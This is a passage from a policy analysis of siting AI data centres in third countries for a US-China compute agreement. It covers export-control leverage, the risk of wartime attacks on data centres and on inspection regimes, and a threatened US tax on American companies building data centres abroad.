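Export control relies mainly on the threat of withholding the supplier's chips, which would not work on the supplier itself. Singapore can't threaten to cut off the United States if American data centres refuse inspectors. The threat would also become weaker against China as Chinese factories made better chips. An agreement between the United States and China would need some other penalty, such as the right to abandon the agreed limits. Singapore's cooperation with Washington is therefore only weak evidence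 that Beijing would cooperate too.

### The risk of attack

A host country far from both rivals may still be close to another war. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may increasingly target data centres to harm their rivals. In early March 2026, after the United States and Israel began their strikes on Iran, Amazon reported that drones had hit two of its data centres in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged another in Bahrain.

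The July US rule may add to the danger because it lets the UAE's armed forces receive advanced chips without a licence. An enemy might suspect that a commercial data centre was doing military work and would have no way to check. Separate military sites could reduce this suspicion, but foreign inspectors would find them harder to enter.

An attack could also make inspectors' earlier evidence unreliable. Staff would evacuate, cameras could lose power, and firefighters might have to break seals. If 2,000 chips burned, a dishonest owner could report losing 2,500 and remove 500 working ones. The draft treaty would help by counting a broken chip as working until someone certifies its destruction, but inspectors might have to search through debris to do so. Surviving chips would also need new checks, because anyone could have had access to them during the emergency.

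If two great powers shared a site, each would have a reason to defend it, but a third state that opposed either of them would have a reason to attack it. Sharing would therefore not necessarily make the site safer. The parties would need to agree in advance who could enter after an attack, how soon inspectors would return and whether the chips should stay locked in the meantime.

### President Trump's threat to tax data centres abroad

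American policy may also become less favourable to overseas sites. On 20 November 2026, the day after the new export rule took effect, President Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres in other countries. *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) quotes his argument that "China will take all of them". Trump also said he would not allow a project in Finland, which TechRadar's *'We're going to keep it all in this country'*, citing the BBC, identifies as Google's plan to invest $15 billion there.

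AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* reports that Trump gave no tax rate, start date or enforcement details, and admitted that he had not yet told his officials. The legal basis is also uncertain. IBTimes UK notes that the US Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and that Trump did not name an existing authority he would use. The Democrats had just won both chambers of the next Congress.

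No such tax is known to have followed by early December. Eleven days after the threat, Helberg promised continued access, which suggested that the State Department still expected AI data centres to operate abroad with American technology. The threat also conflicts with the government's export rules, which give American companies easier access to chips in the UAE and South-East Asia than most of their local competitors.

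Even an unfulfilled threat of a tax matters for a neutral site, because American companies are the most likely operators. A company considering a ten-year contract to run the site would have to allow for a tax that might apply to the whole project. China might find a site without an American operator more acceptable, but under present rules the site would still need American permission to give Chinese users a large share of the chips.
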